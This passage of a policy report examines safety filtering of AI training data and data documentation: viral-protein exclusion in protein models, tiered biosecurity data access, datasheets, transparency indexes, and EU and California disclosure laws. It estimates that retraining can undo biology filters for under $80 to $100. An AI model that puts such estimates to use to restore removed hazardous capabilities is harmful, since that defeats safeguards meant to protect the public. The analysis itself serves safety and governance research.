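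Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The loss was greater in larger models. Unfiltered models got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they increased in size, but filtered models improved only 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones.

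For the models with 650 million parameters, filtering out human viruses removed 0.11% of the collection, while filtering out everything related to viruses removed 4.8%. The narrower filter still worsened viral predictions overall by nearly two-thirds as much as the broader one.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even the largest model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart for less than $80 of computing. Larger models cost more to retrain and needed more data as a share of their original training, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found in language models. Larger protein models learned faster from each example but had more to catch up on.

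The tests measured predictions about proteins, and the team trained each model only once, so these results don't show that anyone can build a virus for $80. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable data, which is low here because most of the relevant sequences are public.

For language models, the study also estimates that undoing the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had the right text. If that text is freely available, filtering achieves much less, and protecting the model means controlling access to the data or the model. The researchers therefore withheld their models, their filtered and removed data, and their code for further training.

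### Open, registered and restricted access

A dataset's maintainers can limit access to it instead of publishing everything or nothing. With registered access, people identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading, as they must for Re-LAION-5B and had to for parts of ROOTS. With restricted access, someone must also approve their purpose, and they may have to use the data inside a secure computer system.

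Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Type of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use and download limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
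| 3 | How readily viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

In secure environments, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Medical researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, for patient records. For AI, a secure environment would also have to stop people from taking out the parameters of a model trained on very hazardous data. The top two levels are therefore hard to combine with open-weight release.

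The levels would apply only to new data, which avoids a hopeless attempt to recall public data but leaves existing viral sequences available. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous data links a virus's genes to its behaviour, because behaviour is hard to predict from genes alone. They admit that several models can already predict how well a virus will do using only sequences. If later models make these predictions accurately, the lower levels will need tighter controls.

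Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and local or regional committees would review those classifications by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many existing American research rules, these would also apply to scientists who take no government money. The proposal is much clearer about who would make decisions than about what would happen to a laboratory that ignored them.

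None of this has official force yet, and support for it is easy to overstate. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. But *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general call to prevent harmful uses of AI, which followed a conference at Asilomar in California.

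Other proposals have different priorities. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) would control who can use risky models and how users' identities are checked. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) presents managed access partly as a way to join up American data that scientists struggle to combine.

The most serious objection is that restrictions could slow the response to a pandemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that the levels might have covered much of the early research on the virus, including work on how mutations affected its ability to enter cells. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. That would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but vaccine researchers also need data on related viruses beforehand. Any data released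 in an emergency would also stay public afterwards.

### When a norm works without followers

Suppose public-interest projects withhold dangerous data and nobody else does. The effect depends on how many people would have relied on the public version, and how many of them can find a substitute:

reduction in misuse = d × (1 − s)

Withholding a public dataset prevents only the misuse that depends on it, or on models trained on it, and that would not continue with something else. If 60% of misuse depends on the dataset and 95% of that would continue, as might be true of virus sequences that several databases publish, withholding it prevents 3% of misuse. If only 20% would continue, because the data came from expensive experiments that nobody has repeated, withholding it prevents 48%. These numbers are invented, but the share that would continue clearly matters a lot, and it is usually high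 for web text.

A substitute has to be convenient as well as available for people to switch to it. Offenders kept using an old image generator that was free and familiar, and many people who misuse models probably lack the skill or patience to retrain one. A safer default could therefore stop some of these people even when retraining costs only $80. It would do little against a well-funded group, or once another developer released an equally good model without the exclusions.

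Withholding data works best before anyone has downloaded it or trained a model on it, so it is more promising for future experiments than for the existing web. A public funder that pays for new measurements of dangerous viruses can require restricted access from the start. Developers elsewhere who ignore the norm would still lack the data unless another laboratory repeated the experiments and published the results.

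## Documentation practice and the rules that require it

When a developer leaves viruses out of a dataset or filters dangerous text from a corpus, others can copy or check that choice only if someone writes it down. BigScience wrote data cards for ROOTS, and the Soofi S consortium published token counts for every source it used. Most developers disclose much less, and the laws that now require disclosure barely cover safety filters.

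### What a datasheet contains

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish a sheet of properties and limits for each component. A datasheet explains why the developers made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what people should use it for, and who maintains it.

A data card is a similar but usually shorter document. On Hugging Face, which hosts many open datasets, the card appears on the dataset's homepage. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) lists the five sections that the Hugging Face community recommends: Dataset Description, Dataset Structure, Dataset Creation, Considerations for Using the Data, and Additional Information. A developer could describe a safety filter under Dataset Creation or Considerations for Using the Data, but no section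 is specifically about filtering.

Below is a short datasheet for an imaginary corpus, Northport News. The safety entries are the ones that real datasheets usually lack.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, March 2026 |
| Purpose | Training language models on local news |
| Contents | 1,200,000 articles from 14 newspapers, 2005 to 2025, before safety filtering |
| Permission | Signed agreements with all 14 publishers, covering training and redistribution |
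| Personal information | Software replaced phone numbers and home addresses; names remain |
| Safety filter: target | Usable instructions for making explosives or poisons |
| Safety filter: rule | A list of 310 terms, then a classifier; the team removed articles scoring above 0.8 |
| Safety filter: amount removed | 2,400 articles (0.2%), which researchers can apply to see |
| Safety filter: harmless articles removed | 180 of 300 removed articles, chosen at random (60%) |
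| Safety filter: dangerous articles missed | 24 of 200 test articles that experts had labelled dangerous (12%) |
| Not filtered | Hate speech, graphic violence, hacking |
| Maintenance | A university library, with a public list of changes |

A historian can see from the 60% that the filter removed a lot of ordinary journalism. Anyone estimating how much harmful text a model would see needs the 12%, which is the fraction of that text the filter misses.

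How the team measures the filter's miss rate also matters. Suppose the team had instead read 3,000 random articles from those it kept and found nothing dangerous. When a random sample of n items contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.1%, or about 1,200 dangerous articles in the finished corpus. The filter caught only about 960 (40% of the 2,400 it removed), so it could have missed more than half of the dangerous articles even if the sample contained none. Test articles give a more useful estimate if they resemble real dangerous articles, but with only 200 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%.

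### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was about 41 out of 100. Training data was among the lowest-scoring subjects. Companies averaged 31% for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15% for disclosing its basic properties, such as size and mix of languages.

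| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release open-weight models but disclosed little about what went into them.

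Three further indicators cover which data processing methods a company used, why it used them, and how it carried them out. A good description of a safety filter would help earn these points, but the definitions don't mention error rates. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on all 34 indicators about the resources behind a model, including these three. Anthropic's few points in that group were all for data acquisition.

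The average score had been 58 in 2024, but the fall doesn't reliably measure growing secrecy, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit reports, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies have been secretive about data in all three editions, so that finding doesn't depend on the change of method.

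Smaller developers also often document little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% listed their training datasets in the metadata. About 29.6% listed the model they were adapted from, and some listed both. Of the 3,338 datasets the audit checked, about a third had no README file, the usual place for a data card, and 96.5% had no file containing the licence's text.

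Licence audits mostly cover developers who disclose something. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) could trace only models that declared their data, and it notes that these models may follow licences better or worse than the rest. It also relied on labels that uploaders chose themselves.

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them and that more than half of the listed licences were wrong.

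Two student studies provide some small-scale evidence on African languages. Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026), in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, rated the legal risk of 249 language projects on four attributes, including how clear the licence was. They rated 60 projects high risk, 144 medium and 45 low. Ngobeni and Hailu (2026), in a paper with the same title, used 38 legal variables and also rated most projects medium or high. Both teams studied the same 249 projects, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. The ratings also depend on how each team weighted its criteria, and a project rated high risk may only have poor paperwork.

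### What would show that a lab copied a public project

Developers disclose so little that public projects clearly haven't made full documentation normal. These projects may still have influenced particular developers, but similarities between their documentation and a developer's are weak evidence of that. IBM's perfect scores on data, for example, could reflect the influence of open projects. They could also reflect what its customers expect, since companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much better than the rest on disclosing the resources behind their models.

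In another example, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that Microsoft's file on its Phi-4 model had the same title, "Data Summary", as Hugging Face's document for its SmolLM3 model. Both documents resemble an official EU template, which would explain most of the similarity, though Microsoft might have copied Hugging Face.

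Stronger evidence would be a lab's statement that it had adopted a project's template, or its use of the project's software. Shared unusual errors would also be evidence, because two teams are unlikely to make the same one independently. The project's practice would have to predate the lab's, and there should be no common source for both, such as a law or a platform's default.

By this standard, the Data Provenance Initiative influenced Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues used the initiative's tools to select datasets whose audited licences were open and whose original sources were in the public domain. But Common Pile is another public-interest project, so its use of the tools doesn't show that a large company changed its practice.

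Platforms have some influence over the form of documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* analysed 7,433 dataset cards and found that 84% of the section titles matched one of 27 that the Hugging Face community suggests. A safety-filter section in the default template would probably spread quickly, although many developers might leave it empty.

The Transparency Index provides the best evidence that outsiders can get companies to disclose more. In 2024 its researchers asked companies to report on a list of indicators, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The effect seems to depend on continued cooperation, which fell sharply the following year.

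*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) attributes the disclosure laws in California and the EU partly to academics who campaigned for the equivalent of nutrition labels on AI data. Their campaign may have done more to change large companies' behaviour than any public corpus, because companies can ignore a good example much more easily than a law.

### Danish Dynaword

Documentation also goes out of date. A developer may remove a source after a complaint, for instance, while the datasheet still lists it. Danish Dynaword, which first appeared in August 2025, tries to prevent this by treating a corpus like open-source software that many people keep improving. Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynaword*, describe how it works:

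1. Someone suggests a source, for example by opening an issue in the project's public repository.
2. The maintainers check that the text is in Danish, that its licence is open, and that whoever distributes it had the right to license it. They can ask university lawyers about difficult cases.
3. The project collects the text with a script that other people can rerun, and adds a datasheet for that source.
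4. Automatic tests check the formatting, documentation and quality.
5. The new text becomes part of a numbered version, and a changelog records what has changed.

If the maintainers reject a source for poor quality, they record the reason. For example, they rejected the Danish part of Common Corpus because errors in the scanned text made most of it unreadable.

The project also requires traceable licences, which state the basis for each claim, as in the Polish corpus Wieszcz-XIX. For *Alice in Wonderland*, the basis to record is the author's death in 1898.

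Versioning helps when a licence turns out to be wrong. An earlier corpus, Danish Gigaword, included copyrighted film subtitles. Dynaword started from Gigaword but left out the subtitles, along with 32 million tokens from Twitter and 100 million from Common Crawl. Anyone with an older version of Dynaword can check the changelog to see which sources the maintainers have since removed.

Dynaword has 4.8 billion tokens, more than four times as many as Gigaword but less than a fifth of the about 26 billion in the Danish part of FineWeb. Companies, public institutions, universities and individuals have contributed to it. Such joint contribution seems a realistic way to share the work of documentation for a small language.

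The automatic tests can confirm that a datasheet has an entry for the licence, but not that the entry is true. Enevoldsen and colleagues admit that people also struggle to review small changes to very large files, which could let someone slip in poisoned text. The project keeps its quality checks light so that users can do their own filtering, and the checks test for coherent, readable Danish rather than dangerous content.

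But the same mechanism could cover safety. A test could reject any contribution unless its datasheet gives the filter's target, rule and error rate, or states that nobody filtered the text. Other projects could then reuse the test as easily as any other code.

### The EU's training-content summary

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source developers, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the summary's format.

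The summary's first section covers the provider, the model and the types of data. The second covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, users' data, synthetic data and any other sources. The third covers how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the summary has to appear on the provider's website and wherever the provider publicly distributes the model, by the time the model launches in Europe.

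The timetable is the same as for the copyright duty. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and older models have an extra year. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market as well as fine its provider.

The biggest gap for safety is that the third section covers only illegal content, such as abuse images. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is usually legal. If one developer removed every dangerous biology paper from its corpus and another kept them all, the template would not require their summaries to show this difference.

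The rest of the template is also fairly loose. Providers can disclose less about licensed data than about other kinds, so a provider that trained almost entirely on licensed text would tick the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the Commission for accepting broad ranges where it had proposed precise figures. The blogger Maynard adds that nobody audits the answers.

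Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found four, for SmolLM3, the Swiss model Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and the image generator Bria, plus the Microsoft file. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

They then graded the five documents on up to 242 points of transparency and usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
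|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | 88% | 71% |
| Bria | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 25% |

Apertus, a publicly backed project, came first, and Blankvoort and colleagues recommend it as an example for other providers. Microsoft's file did badly partly because Microsoft answered a question about public training data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft also never labelled the file as the official summary, so it may not have intended it as one.

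These grades measure how well a provider filled in the template, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria scored highly although it used only licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail. A provider could also get top marks without mentioning dangerous knowledge.

The AI Office has since begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) still described early compliance with the European and Californian rules as vague.

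### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data in 12 categories, for systems released since January 2022 (Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). The categories include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, any personal information or copyrighted material, and the use of synthetic data (Popular AI newsletter, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

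Developers have to state whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why. This disclosure is more relevant to safety than anything in the EU template, but a company could probably comply with a sentence such as "We removed harmful text to make the model safer", without giving the filtering rule, the amount of text removed or the error rate.

The law covers free systems and has no general exemption for small developers or open-weight models. A nonprofit that releases a model to the public would therefore have much the same duty as OpenAI. An organisation that only supplies data, as Common Crawl does, wouldn't have to publish anything.

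The published summaries are very general. OpenAI has one summary for all its systems, which lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Orr points out that copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic's summary obviously fails the spirit of the law, but also that the law demands too much detail on unimportant matters.

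California may not be able to demand more. Its AI training-transparency law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. xAI has also sued, arguing that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing it to speak and to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

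An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. At the hearing, one judge asked where California's power to demand information ends. In its brief in the case, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that people need more transparency to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

xAI says that even a partial list of its sources could show competitors which data to collect. This is a reasonable concern about sources, but it is much weaker for safety filters. A rival would gain little from learning that a filter misses 12% of dangerous documents, while a researcher assessing the model would learn a lot.

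Orr objects that more detailed disclosure would still leave out the reasons behind a dataset. Companies don't explain how their crawlers choose pages, for example, and tidy documentation hides how messy the decisions were. He is right that a reader can't challenge a decision without knowing why someone made it. But an error rate is useful even without the reasoning, because other developers can compare it with their own.

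### Conditions on public money

Governments can also require documentation when they pay for a dataset. A clause in the standard grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires recipients to write a data management plan and keep it up to date, deposit their data in a trusted repository, and make it as open as possible and as closed as necessary. They also have to publish basic records about each dataset, including its description, authors and licence. The clause doesn't specifically require them to report what they filtered out or how accurate the filtering was.

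The US National Institutes of Health has had a similar rule since January 2023. Researchers who generate scientific data must submit a plan for managing and sharing it, and follow the approved version as a condition of the grant.

These conditions bind only the grant recipients. Horizon Europe helped to fund HPLT, the web corpus that supplied much of the German text for Soofi S. HPLT's partners had to follow the grant agreement, but the Soofi S consortium didn't take on their duties by downloading the corpus. A funder that wanted documentation duties to pass to later users would need to require a licence that imposes them, which could make the data harder to combine with other sources.

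A public supercomputing centre could also make a complete datasheet, with error rates for any safety filter, a condition of a project's next allocation of computing time. This would require very little of the centre, and projects that depend on the computer would have a strong reason to comply. Enevoldsen and colleagues credit the Danish government for funding and the Danish e-Infrastructure Consortium for computing time, but they present their datasheets as good practice in the field rather than as a requirement of either body.

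Governments can use purchasing to require documentation from companies that don't need grants. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain certain documents, including a model, system or data card, when buying language models. Since a model card can be enough, a supplier may not have to describe its training data in any detail. The EU has published template contract clauses that go further by setting requirements for how suppliers of high-risk AI systems collect and prepare their data, but public bodies don't have to use them.

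A government purchasing contract binds only the supplier, but the supplier may sell the same model to thousands of other customers. Those customers would benefit from the documentation only if they could read it, so the government would have to require the supplier to publish it.
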